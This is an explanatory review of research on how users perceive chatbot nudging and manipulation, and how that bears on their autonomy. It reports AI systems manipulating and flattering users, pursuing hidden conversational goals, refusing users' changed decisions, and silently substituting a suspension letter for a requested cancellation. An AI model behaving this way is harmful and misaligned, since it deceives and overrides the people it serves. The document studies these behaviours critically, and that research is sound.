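# How users perceive nudging and manipulation by chatbots, and what this means for their autonomy

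## What counts as nudging or manipulation by a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. People consult chatbots about purchases, symptoms, elections and emails, and what a reply includes, along with its wording, tone and timing, can affect what they do next. Steering is a neutral word for any influence by a chatbot that makes one belief or choice more likely than another.

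Some researchers ask users what steering they noticed, whether they minded it, and whether the choice still felt like their own. Others measure how much the chatbot influenced people. The results often disagree, and they are harder to reconcile because authors define "nudge", "persuasion" and "manipulation" differently.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a user, tired after a bad week, asks a chatbot which light helps with sleep. A chatbot that only informs her would explain that dim, warm light in the evening disturbs sleep less than bright, bluish light, and that almost any warm-white bulb will do.

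A nudge presents the same facts in a way that predictably shifts people's choices, without removing any option or greatly changing its price or the effort needed to choose it. For example, a shop's chatbot might list four bulbs and put one at the top with an offer to add it to the customer's basket. The other three cost the same, and she can ask for one of them in a few words. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle influences that get people to make better choices, according to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a shop's chatbot may nudge for the shop's benefit, so it is safer to leave the customer's benefit out of the definition.

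Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind or choice, whether by good reasons or other means. In the best case, the reply openly recommends one bulb, explains that it dims further than the others at the same price, and points to a test the user can look up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion. The goal is open, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

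Suppose the user mentioned last week that she is afraid of losing her job. The chatbot brings this up, warns that she could lose her job after another week of bad light, and urges her to order tonight. Or it says that one bulb won a careful comparison that never took place. Both replies are manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it. The false comparison is also deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. If the chatbot refused to discuss anything else until she bought a bulb, that would be coercion, which takes options away.

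If the bulb is a bad buy for her, the manipulative replies are dark patterns too. The term comes from web design, and for a chatbot it covers any way of talking that steers users against their own interests or intentions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sort chatbots' dark patterns into eleven kinds, from needless follow-up questions to undisclosed favouritism towards a brand.

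Authors disagree on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues say it is. Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023), in *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, reserve "persuasion" for influence that is open and easy to resist, and contrast it with manipulation. The broader definition is more useful for interpreting experiments, because a change of mind after a chat may come from good reasons, tricks, or a mixture that nobody can separate afterwards.

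Nudges are the hardest kind of influence to classify. A surgeon can describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to mention one of these first, just as a list of bulbs has to start with some bulb. Noggle's entry compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another but are not entitled to shove a rival out of the door on purpose. For Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues, whether a nudge is manipulative depends on how visible it is and how easily a person can resist it. That seems about right for the list of bulbs. If the chatbot said that it put one bulb first because the shop pays for the top place, the nudge would be much more acceptable, even with the order unchanged.

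Many definitions also require manipulation to be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for instance, focuses on the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) more cautiously describes manipulation as often covert. The cautious version is preferable here because guilt trips and nagging are plain to see, and most people would still call them manipulative. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also mean that no user could ever correctly report it while it was happening, and researchers should test whether users can do so. Philosophers still dispute both the definition and what manipulation does to a person's autonomy.

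### Feeling free and being free

Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. Perceived autonomy is a person's feeling that a choice is their own, which researchers usually measure by asking them. Agency is the capacity to form intentions and act on them, though some studies use the word to mean the sense of who is leading a conversation.

Research on human-computer interaction (HCI) does not distinguish very well between what people are materially able to do or decide and how free or in control they feel. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from three decades of HCI research and found that only 58 explicitly defined either agency or autonomy. Eighty of the papers dealt only with material ability, 46 only with feelings of freedom or control, and 33 with both. Readers who see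 a claim that "the system supported user autonomy" therefore have to check which of the two was measured.

People can feel more strongly that an action is their own even when a machine is causing it. In two of the studies that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, experimenters used electrical stimulation to make participants' muscles respond to an event before the participants could respond themselves. When the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, but still delivered it before the person could react, participants felt more strongly that the action was theirs. This result can't be applied directly to a decision such as buying a light bulb, which takes longer than a muscle twitch and involves reasons.

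Whether a user feels free or pushed does not show whether the chatbot changed her choice. The user with the sleep problem might pick the top bulb and sincerely report a free choice, although a different order would have led her to another bulb. She might also resent a pushy sentence and then buy exactly what she had already meant to buy. The fact that she pressed the button herself does not show whether she was steered either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that, in delegated work, keeping the final say over whether to use something an AI produced does not by itself establish control over what it does.

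Detection is a user noticing that a chatbot has steered them, whether or not they object. Reactance is the urge to resist, or do the opposite, when people feel their freedom is threatened. Users may detect a nudge and be grateful for it, or detect manipulation and give in anyway. For example, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work in which users identified a manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them.

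### How steering gets into a reply

The most direct way to make a chatbot steer users is to give it a hidden instruction. The company that offers the chatbot, called the operator, can put a system prompt before every conversation, which users ordinarily do not see. A shop, for example, could write "recommend our own bulb first" there. Akbulut and colleagues used a system prompt in their experiment to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro the covert goal of moving the participant towards one side of a question. One version of the prompt also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Another gave the goal without the tactics and forbade the model to invent misinformation or deceive.

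Steering can also arise from training, without any instruction. Developers commonly adjust a model by having people rate its replies and rewarding the kinds that earn high ratings. Raters like answers that seem helpful, including ones that agree with or praise the user. According to Shi and colleagues, this can lead to exaggerated flattery regardless of the facts. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. For example, if a user says she is sure that bright blue light helps her sleep, a sycophantic model will praise the idea.

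In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain more exactly why this happens. A system has an incentive to change some state of a person if its actions can affect that state and the state affects the system's reward. For example, flattery improves the user's mood, and a better mood raises the rating that training maximises. Even so, the system may never learn to act on this incentive during training. The risk is greater when the reward covers a long period of use, because habits take many conversations to form. Carroll and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism, in which models imitate the large amount of human manipulation in the text they learn from.

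Commercial interests can also lead a chatbot to nudge users. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in the United States in February 2026 and had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. It labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer, keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health, and states that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. In October, Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt. A labelled ad beside an answer differs from a paid preference inside it, which users would have no obvious way to spot, but the ad can still steer them. OpenAI observes that people often come to ChatGPT while working towards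 a decision, which is when advertisers would like to reach them.

Remembering the user may make a chatbot's other routes of influence more effective. A chatbot that stores past conversations has a record, for example, of the user's fear of losing her job. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a work on robots, argues that personal relevance amplifies influence and with it the risk to a user's judgment. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which messages that an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In a much larger set they cite, personalisation added little, and the number of facts in a reply accounted for most of the persuasive effect. The results may differ partly because each team meant something different by personalisation.

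Small choices about manner can also nudge users, such as how warm or confident a chatbot sounds and whether it ends on a question. "Shall I plan your whole evening routine?" keeps the conversation going whether or not the user wanted a routine. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined apps that offer an artificial friend or partner and identified six manipulative ways they respond when a user says goodbye. Intense or impolite replies were more likely to provoke a backlash, whereas a hint that the user was about to miss something could prolong the chat without the user noticing.

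### Intended and unintended steering

Some of this steering is deliberate, as when someone writes the system prompt, sells ad space or trains a model to lengthen sessions. Other steering is unintended, as when training for helpfulness produces flattery. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026), a review of 28 studies, cites an example from web design. Researchers used neutral prompts to ask LLMs to build websites, and every site contained at least one deceptive element, such as an obscured way to opt out.

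Whether unintended steering counts as manipulation depends on how much intent manipulation requires. Noggle's entry gives the example of a hypothetical algorithm that tests many versions of a screen and keeps whichever one people stay on longest. It could easily end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could argue that manipulation requires intent, that it does not, or that the fault lies in carelessness about how the influence works. Shi and colleagues avoid the question and define dark patterns by their effect on users, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was planned.

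Research on perception can sensibly set aside whether a chatbot's influence was intended, since users cannot tell. "Great choice, you clearly know what you need" reads the same whether a marketing department requested it or it emerged from training. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a company can delete an instruction in a minute but may struggle even to find a habit that came from training. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, even when they did not intend it.

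### What changes when the influence is a conversation

Most dark patterns on the web are visible parts of a page, such as a pre-ticked box or a countdown timer. Outsiders can therefore count them, and Shi and colleagues cite an audit that found thousands across roughly 11,000 shopping sites. A chatbot's influence lies in the language itself. Each sentence about a product may be accurate while the emphasis, confident tone and omissions steer the user. This leaves no separate element for the user to distrust or for an auditor to record.

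Unlike a countdown timer, a chatbot can also adapt its influence to a user's doubts. If the user objects that a product is too expensive, the chatbot can offer a cheaper model, a reason to spend more, or sympathy, and it can choose among these using everything the user has typed so far. *AI Watchdog* stresses this shift from fixed designs to manipulation that a system generates in real time for one person. Two users who ask the same question may therefore receive different treatment without knowing it.

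A chatbot also seems like a person. People respond socially to computers that show even slight human traits, a tendency researchers have long studied, and fluent conversation invites this response more strongly than a web form does. Zinke-Wehlmann describes a study in which participants complained of conversational agents that played on their emotions, pushed them, mothered them or turned passive-aggressive. The same social response can make users trust a chatbot that sounds confident and feel slightly rude refusing it.

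### How researchers study perception and influence

No single method captures both what users perceive and what the chatbot did to them.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Ask users to recall and interpret their own conversations | What people noticed, resented or welcomed, but not steering that escaped them |
| Scenario interview | Show people prepared replies and discuss them | Which cues people recognise when they are looking, and how they judge them |
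| Ethnography | Follow people's everyday use for weeks or longer, sometimes with diaries | How perceptions change with habit and setting; influence stays uncertain without a comparison group |
| Randomised experiment | Assign people to different replies by chance and compare the outcomes | How far the replies moved people, and whether those people noticed, if the researchers ask |
| Analysis of logs | Examine records of real conversations | How often steering language occurs and how users answer it, but not what they felt or would otherwise have done |
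| Survey | Put the same questions to many people | How common a belief or feeling is, including beliefs about influence that may be wrong |

Shi and colleagues' study is a good example of a scenario interview. They showed 34 people, all aged 18 to 29, eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and discussed the differences with them for 60 to 90 minutes. The recruitment notice did not mention manipulation, so that participants would not be on their guard. But participants could compare two replies side by side, while people ordinarily see only one when they use a chatbot. The method is good for learning why a phrase strikes someone as manipulative, but it probably overstates how often the same person would notice it in ordinary use.

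In nine experimental studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and faced tasks with real consequences, including one that involved money. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading, which is a stricter test than a comparison with no reading at all. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so counting those tactics in chat logs may not show how much users were influenced.

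Even in an experiment, it is hard to find out what participants noticed. They may be mistaken about how the system works, and Carroll and colleagues point out that merely asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. The timing of the questions also matters, because experiments that conceal a goal normally end with a debriefing in which researchers reveal it. Researchers can treat answers given before the debriefing as evidence of detection, and use later answers to learn how people judge the steering once they know about it.

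## What does it feel like to be steered over weeks of conversation?

In a single chat, users have little chance to notice a pattern in how a chatbot treats them. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot named Day, gave it hidden conversational goals, and had 22 adults talk to it for about a month in the summer of 2025. The participants held about 192 sessions with Day, totaling some 75 hours. The researchers did not show them Day's instructions until an interview at the end.

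### Day's hidden strategies

Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI chatbot that imitated human behaviour, but not that it followed a strategy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Day's replies. Its system prompt cast Day as a close friend with a body, forbade it to call itself an AI, and encouraged it to say when it was bored. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the participant's entire chat history and wrote a plan for Claude to follow. The plan contained a psychological profile of the participant, advice on how to talk to them, shared memories to bring up, and goals for the conversation.

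Every plan followed either a depth ("vertical") or a breadth ("horizontal") strategy. Under the depth strategy, Day stayed on a topic and kept asking follow-up questions even when the participant deflected them. Under the breadth strategy, Day changed the subject often and looked for parts of the participant's life that had not yet come up. Both strategies aimed to get people to talk about themselves, and neither promoted a product or an opinion, so Day mainly steered the topic and how much participants disclosed.

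Which strategy participants got depended on the date: Day used depth until 22 July, breadth for the next month, and then depth again. Eighteen participants experienced both, 14 of them depth first, so most people who found the breadth version flighty were already used to a persistent one. No one used a version of Day without a strategy. Yun and colleagues did not set out to compare the two strategies, and their design can't show how much either one changed what people disclosed.

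The interview had three stages. Participants first spent 20 minutes going through their own chat history with a researcher and highlighting anything that struck them. They then spent ten minutes reading anonymised excerpts from other people's chats with Day, which often led them to suspect a pattern. In the last stage, which took at least ten minutes, the researchers opened Day's files on the participant: the profile, the advice, the stored memories and the goals.

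### What participants noticed without being told

Half of the participants (11 of 22) said that Day sometimes felt as if it had its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. A student of Korean literature said of the constant questions, "I felt like I'm pushed." A business student said, "I was just responding to Day, who had more control." The breadth strategy irritated people for a different reason. A game developer complained that Day changed the subject "every 5 answers", although he also found that the depth strategy went on too long. Four participants liked Day's initiative, and one of them thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

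These participants had noticed pushiness, but hardly any of them seem to have guessed that a written plan was behind it. They also had the transcript open while recalling it, which makes patterns easier to see than they are during a chat. On the other hand, the interviews were loosely structured, so some people may have noticed the pushiness and never mentioned it. The count of 11 of 22 could therefore be too high or too low.

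The participants were probably better than average at noticing steering. Yun and colleagues used snowball sampling, in which participants and acquaintances pass the invitation on. The average age was 24, and most participants were students or graduates. The group included doctoral students in technology and a man working in machine learning, and seven participants named technical curiosity as a motive. The study setting also affected what participants disclosed. A business analyst said she felt she had to reveal more about herself than she normally would to an AI because she thought the study was about values.

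Many participants pushed back. Eleven tested what Day could do, and eight consciously limited what they told it. An accounting consultant ignored Day's questions and asked her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him". A doctoral student took over the role of interviewer. A historian ended one session after ten messages because Day annoyed her.

Day still influenced participants. Twelve followed its suggestions. One man went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day suggested it, and others stopped mid-chat to meditate for about five minutes before reporting back. Thirteen became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details about them, an effect that serves a strategy aimed at disclosure. A history graduate who had been feeding Day absurd stories stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone".

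Some of the replies that felt most spontaneous came almost word for word from the system prompt. When one participant tried to close a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now." He was startled, and remembered it as one of the first times Day seemed different from an ordinary tool. But the prompt included nearly the same line, "C'mon, that's it? Gimme something more", as an example of what to write to someone who seemed uninterested. It also described Day as able to feel emotional pain, which probably explains some of the hurt that participants felt guilty about causing. Participants noticed these replies, and some liked them, but they attributed them to Day's personality rather than to its instructions.

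### What the reveal changed

The files were personal. One participant's file listed the goal of understanding the roots of their guilt and how it affected their relationships, and advised Day to "gently challenge" their habit of treating kindness as a transaction. A good friend might try the same thing, but would not usually write it down as an objective beforehand.

According to Yun and colleagues, learning about Day's goals changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations, but in different ways. "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," said the man who worked in machine learning. The student of Korean literature concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". The accounting consultant was unconcerned, reasoning that nobody has to understand a vacuum cleaner to use it. A student of biology and economics approved of the design because it had saved him from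 talking to "a wet blanket", but he would have preferred not to know about it, because he expected that knowing the mechanics would make him spend future chats looking for hooks.

Eleven participants looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but the breadth strategy never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence Day. Yet 16 of the 22 still credited Day with adapting to them, and participants kept saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

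Knowing how a chatbot works does not reliably remove the feeling that it acts for itself. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom called the AI a romantic partner. One had set a timer that woke her companion while she was away. Once, it looked up the website of a school that she had regretted not attending and had mentioned only in passing. She was moved, even though she had set the timer, because "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment." She has a point, because the timer controlled only when the model ran, and the model's output determined what it did. Day's participants were in a weaker position, because much of what they took for a response to them would have happened whatever they did, and only the researchers could have told them so.

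A detailed profile can also impress people more than it alarms them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had an AI infer 20 participants' values from the same chats with Day and explain those values back to them. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect people.

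After the reveal, 12 of Day's 22 participants wanted some control over its behaviour. They wished they could tell it to "stop digging so deep" when they were tired, or to stay on a subject until they felt like moving on. These modest requests would let Day keep taking the initiative while giving users a say in when and how hard it pushes. This fits the researchers' proposal that users should be able to see a chatbot's strategy on demand. Participants gave all of these reactions within minutes of seeing the files, and nobody checked whether they would have talked to Day differently the following week.

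### Who was in control?

Yun and colleagues argue that control of the conversations arose jointly, turn by turn, rather than belonging to either side. They describe this with a grid that has three rows for the actors (human, AI, and hybrid, meaning both together) and four columns for what an actor does: intention (forming a goal), execution (acting on it with some effect), adaptation (adjusting to what comes back), and delimitation (setting limits).

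One example of human intention is the doctoral student who said he wanted to be the one to start a topic. For AI execution, the paper quotes the history graduate, who said that Day "railroaded" the conversation onto different paths. In an example of hybrid adaptation, the same doctoral student asked Day to be more critical, and it began to criticise him.

The grid is useful for sorting remarks because it separates different kinds of control. A participant can set firm limits on what she discloses while Day chooses every topic. The grid is less useful for judging who had more control overall. When a participant merely acknowledged a suggestion, the researchers coded only the AI's agency. When he acted on it, by going to the bookshop for example, they added human execution and hybrid agency. That is fair as a description, since he did go himself. But it means that whenever Day's suggestions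 worked, the researchers coded more human and hybrid agency, so a chatbot that steered people very effectively would appear to share a lot of control with them.

Participants and Day plausibly had joint control of the turns, since each influenced what the other wrote next, but this is less plausible for the goals. Day's planning model had read everything a participant had typed, whereas the participant could not see the profile, the goals or the date on which the strategy would switch. Even refusing to discuss something could affect the next plan, because the breadth strategy's instructions were to look for gaps in Day's information about the person, and a subject someone had carefully avoided could look like a gap.

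Yun and colleagues describe the power to disconnect as the human's ultimate power, while Day had only the power of suggestion. Participants did disconnect, but they spent an average of 3.4 hours with Day when the study required 40 minutes. The researchers interpret the extra time as a sign of genuine engagement. They may be right, but Day also had instructions to notice flagging interest in established conversations and bring the person back in, so some of the time people spent with it may have resulted from steering.

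A much larger experiment suggests that a friendly chatbot can become harder to leave even if it doesn't become more enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the UK talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned participants to the different versions at random. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month participants became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

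Across the experiment, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking accounted for only part of this. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed the pattern. The effect is modest, and most people could presumably still stop using the AI without much trouble, but stopping became harder for some as the weeks went by.

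The effect of saying no within a conversation varies too, and users cannot see the difference, because programs that handle a refusal differently could all accept it in the same friendly words. Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants, without running it. In a companion called N.E.K.O, the program waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game. In an assistant called GAIA, a prompt instructs the model not to repeat offers that the user has declined, which works only as long as the model complies. The companion app Miru adds the user's responses to its messages to a record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that would show that record to the user.

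The company that provides the chatbot is a third party to these conversations. In Day's case the researchers filled this role, and when they switched the strategy, some participants supposed that Day was having an off day. The stakes can be higher on commercial services. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in long relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and almost 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users described their companion as "censored" or "lobotomized", and few blamed the companion itself.

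The survey respondents still rated themselves as the biggest influence on the relationship, with no statistically clear difference between the companion and the company. They had some grounds for confidence, since many wrote standing instructions for their companion, kept documents of shared memories, or moved it to another company's model when an update spoiled it. But interviewees also reported companions that resisted a change of topic or seemed reluctant to end a conversation. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from companion communities after the backlash against GPT-5, so their sample may overrepresent people who felt strongly about the company's interference.

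These findings concern agency and don't settle whether participants were autonomous. Yun and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate concept and state that they did not study it. A person can easily have one without the other. Someone who led every conversation with Day may have disclosed things that she would not, on reflection, have wanted to share. One participant deliberately let Day lead, telling it "I'll let you be you", and perhaps he got exactly the kind of conversation he valued. To judge whether participants were autonomous, researchers would have to ask them, after they had seen the files, whether they endorsed what they had disclosed.

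### Changing course after a long history

Day's memory made people feel understood, but it also made some topics hard to leave behind. The student of Korean literature tried to move on from law school, but Day kept bringing it up. A history like this could matter more when a user asks for something that contradicts it. Wei Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (October 2026) examines that conflict. Yang calls the problem relational schema lock-in, in which an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request without permission.

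Yang began with 118 public reports of chatbots that resisted or redirected their users, or that held to earlier instructions. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, said the user was procrastinating, and refused. In another, a programmer had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for it anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Unlike the first user, he had authorised the assistant to hold him to a rule. These reports cannot show how common the behaviour is, because people post about what annoys or amuses them.

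Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. Over ten rounds, each model helped a simulated executive think through the earlier removal of a senior employee. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter contradicting the position they had reached together. The models failed to deliver a usable letter in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered one in only 4 of its 45 runs, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests without the conversation history and delivered every time, so the history must have made the difference. Of the 197 letters delivered with the history, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording.

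In another scenario, a founder talked through a stock market listing, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses followed that decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that merely paused or delayed the listing.

To find out what people do with such a letter, Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants in the United States. Each managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After a major backer pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The researchers had scripted the assistant's replies, which differed between randomly assigned groups. Depending on the group, the assistant complied, questioned the decision, openly resisted it, or asked whether participants wanted its opinion. It gave one group a letter that suspended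 the investment instead of cancelling it, without flagging the change.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent the substituted letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied (60 people) | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Substituted a suspension (60 people) | 7 | 45 | 8 |

Three quarters of the people who received the altered letter sent it, although the full text was on their screens. They also rated the assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision, or to have tried to change their mind, than people whose assistant had obeyed. Participants noticed when the assistant openly questioned or resisted their decision. Only 47% to 60% of them sent anything, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. When the assistant asked permission before giving advice, a similar share (61%) sent a letter. Open resistance kept more people from sending a letter, but only the altered letter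 led people to carry out a different decision from the one they had made.

Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they finally intended suspension and only 11 still said cancellation, so it would be too strong to say that all 45 acted against their will. Even in the group whose assistant complied, 43% went back to suspension, so many participants were not firmly committed to a decision about imaginary money. Yang measured intention only after the letters had gone out, so reading the letter may have persuaded the 34, or they may have changed their account to fit what they had just done. The 11 are clearer evidence that people can send something that conflicts with what they still say they want.

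The study's design may also have made the altered letter easier to accept. Participants could not edit it and had to approve it, hold it back or request changes. They got a cancellation letter only if they named the actual problem, and asking for softer wording left the suspension in. People using a real assistant could rewrite the sentence, though they might also read it less carefully than study participants.

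Yang's experiments built up a history within one long interaction, and no one has tested whether the same thing happens when an assistant carries memories from one session to the next. *TransMem* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which systems with long-term memory persistently struggle to track changing preferences, which would make stale assumptions about a user more likely. That is a different mistake from the one in Yang's experiments, where the assistant had just received a plain instruction to cancel and wrote a suspension instead. A user could correct a stale assumption by stating the new preference, but Yang's participants had already stated theirs.

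## Which kinds of steering do people recognise as manipulative?

In Yang's experiment, participants noticed when the assistant argued with their decision, but three quarters of those who received a quietly altered letter sent it. Some kinds of steering are evidently easier to spot than others. Shi and colleagues compared eleven kinds by interviewing 34 people. Participants read a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request and discussed both.

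### Eleven dark patterns

Shi and colleagues began with a list of dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites and LLMs. They checked it against 482 incidents involving chatbots or LLMs in two public databases, and added a pattern when several incidents from different sources did not fit the list. For example, news reports described commercial "digital companions" that role-played romance or sex with users, some of them minors. This went well beyond flattery, so they made it a separate pattern. They sorted the patterns into five categories and prepared one scenario for each pattern.

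| What the pattern affects | Pattern | What the chatbot does in the scenario | Recognised by (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Padding | Gives a long answer to a programmer who had asked for a short one | 19 |
| | Excessive flattery | Guesses an IQ of 130 to 140 for a user who had asked for no flattery | 17 |
| | Simulated intimacy | Plays a Disney princess and turns sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 |
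| Beliefs | Sycophantic agreement | Praises a user for stopping their medication | – |
| | Ideological steering | Slants an answer about a US election | – |
| Privacy | Unprompted intimate questions | Turns a dull chat personal without invitation | – |
| | Profiling | Draws on earlier chats to make inferences about the user | – |
| Decisions | Brand favouritism | Adds Amazon products to advice about light and sleep | 31 |
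| | Simulated authority | Claims to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Transparency | Opaque training sources | Summarises a paywalled article in detail | 15 |
| | Opaque reasoning | Lists academic references that it has probably invented | – |

The study's text gives exact counts for the six patterns with a number in the table. On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns. The lowest score was 2, and some people recognised all 11.

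The list is not complete, and Shi and colleagues do not present it as such. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a later taxonomy of 37 patterns by Ruchika Joshi, Adinawa Adjagbodjou and Michal Luria.

Each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so the counts do not rank how visible the patterns are in general. A high count may reflect an extreme example. In the simulated intimacy scenario, a chatbot made sexual advances to a child, and participants might well have accepted a milder romance between adults. The low counts for flattery and padding are more surprising, because the users in those scenarios had explicitly asked for no flattery and for a concise answer, respectively. Roughly half of the participants saw nothing manipulative even though the chatbot ignored these requests.

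The counts also depend on the researchers' label being right, which is doubtful for the paywalled article. The user wants the content and gets it, and it isn't obvious which belief or choice the chatbot is steering. Some of the 19 people who did not object may have understood the situation and thought it wasn't manipulation.

### What gave the steering away

Participants reacted fastest when the chatbot broke a strong social norm. All but three objected to the princess, and the fake counsellor's licence number immediately made people suspicious. One participant pointed out that somebody might follow the advice and come to harm.

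Participants were also quick to notice an agenda. Nearly everyone thought the product links looked like advertising, and many doubted that the election answer was neutral. One participant said the answer seemed designed to make them feel bad about one party, but admitted that a supporter of the other side would probably be happy with it, believe it and share it. If so, people may notice political steering mainly when it goes against their own views, although the study did not test this.

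Participants also noticed less dramatic cues. The long answer to the programmer annoyed people who felt it wasted their time. Some suspected the chatbot had made up the academic references to look authoritative. Many saw personal questions and inferences from old conversations as snooping. Participants who recognised the IQ estimate as manipulative complained that the chatbot praised the user without giving any real reason.

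Some of these cues are unreliable signs of manipulation. A badly written answer wastes time even if it wasn't designed to prolong the chat, and a chatbot can draw on earlier conversations simply to be useful. Day's memory, for example, made more than half of its users more forthcoming. In the scenario interviews, participants read about somebody else's past disclosures and had no relationship with the chatbot themselves, which probably made its use of those disclosures seem more intrusive.

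Past experience with chatbots helped participants recognise manipulative patterns. One woman recognised the invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims. Another participant had asked a chatbot for product advice and received random Amazon links. A third had unexpectedly been asked about their boss while discussing their career. People who learn from such encounters will presumably be slower to notice a tactic they have never met. How well participants thought they understood AI was not clearly related to how many patterns they recognised.

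### Why people missed it

People seem to have missed the steering most often because it looked like ordinary good manners. They expect a chatbot to be nice and to agree with them, so praise gave them little reason for suspicion, and they could explain a long answer as thoroughness. A psychology student called a chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming". When she saw a more responsible reply, she began to wonder whether the user might be making a mistake, and felt that the first reply had deceived her.

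People also missed the steering because they were focused on their task. Several participants looked for the answer to the programming question, found it, and thought everything was fine. They became alert only when the extra material got in the way.

Finally, some people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. A student of human-computer interaction, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would assume the chatbot was right to put her in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Another participant took a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact". An engineer was uncomfortable with the personal question and felt it crossed a line, but did not call it manipulative, so a simple count of who recognised the pattern leaves out his discomfort.

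Participants found it harder to recognise manipulation when the subject was unfamiliar. Some knew little about US election procedures or programming, and struggled even after the interviewer had explained the background. They didn't know what a fair answer would look like, so they could judge the chatbot's answer only by its tone.

### Recognition in an ordinary chat

The interviews made manipulation easier to detect than usual. Participants could compare two replies, and they had a reason to look for manipulation because the researchers asked them about it directly.

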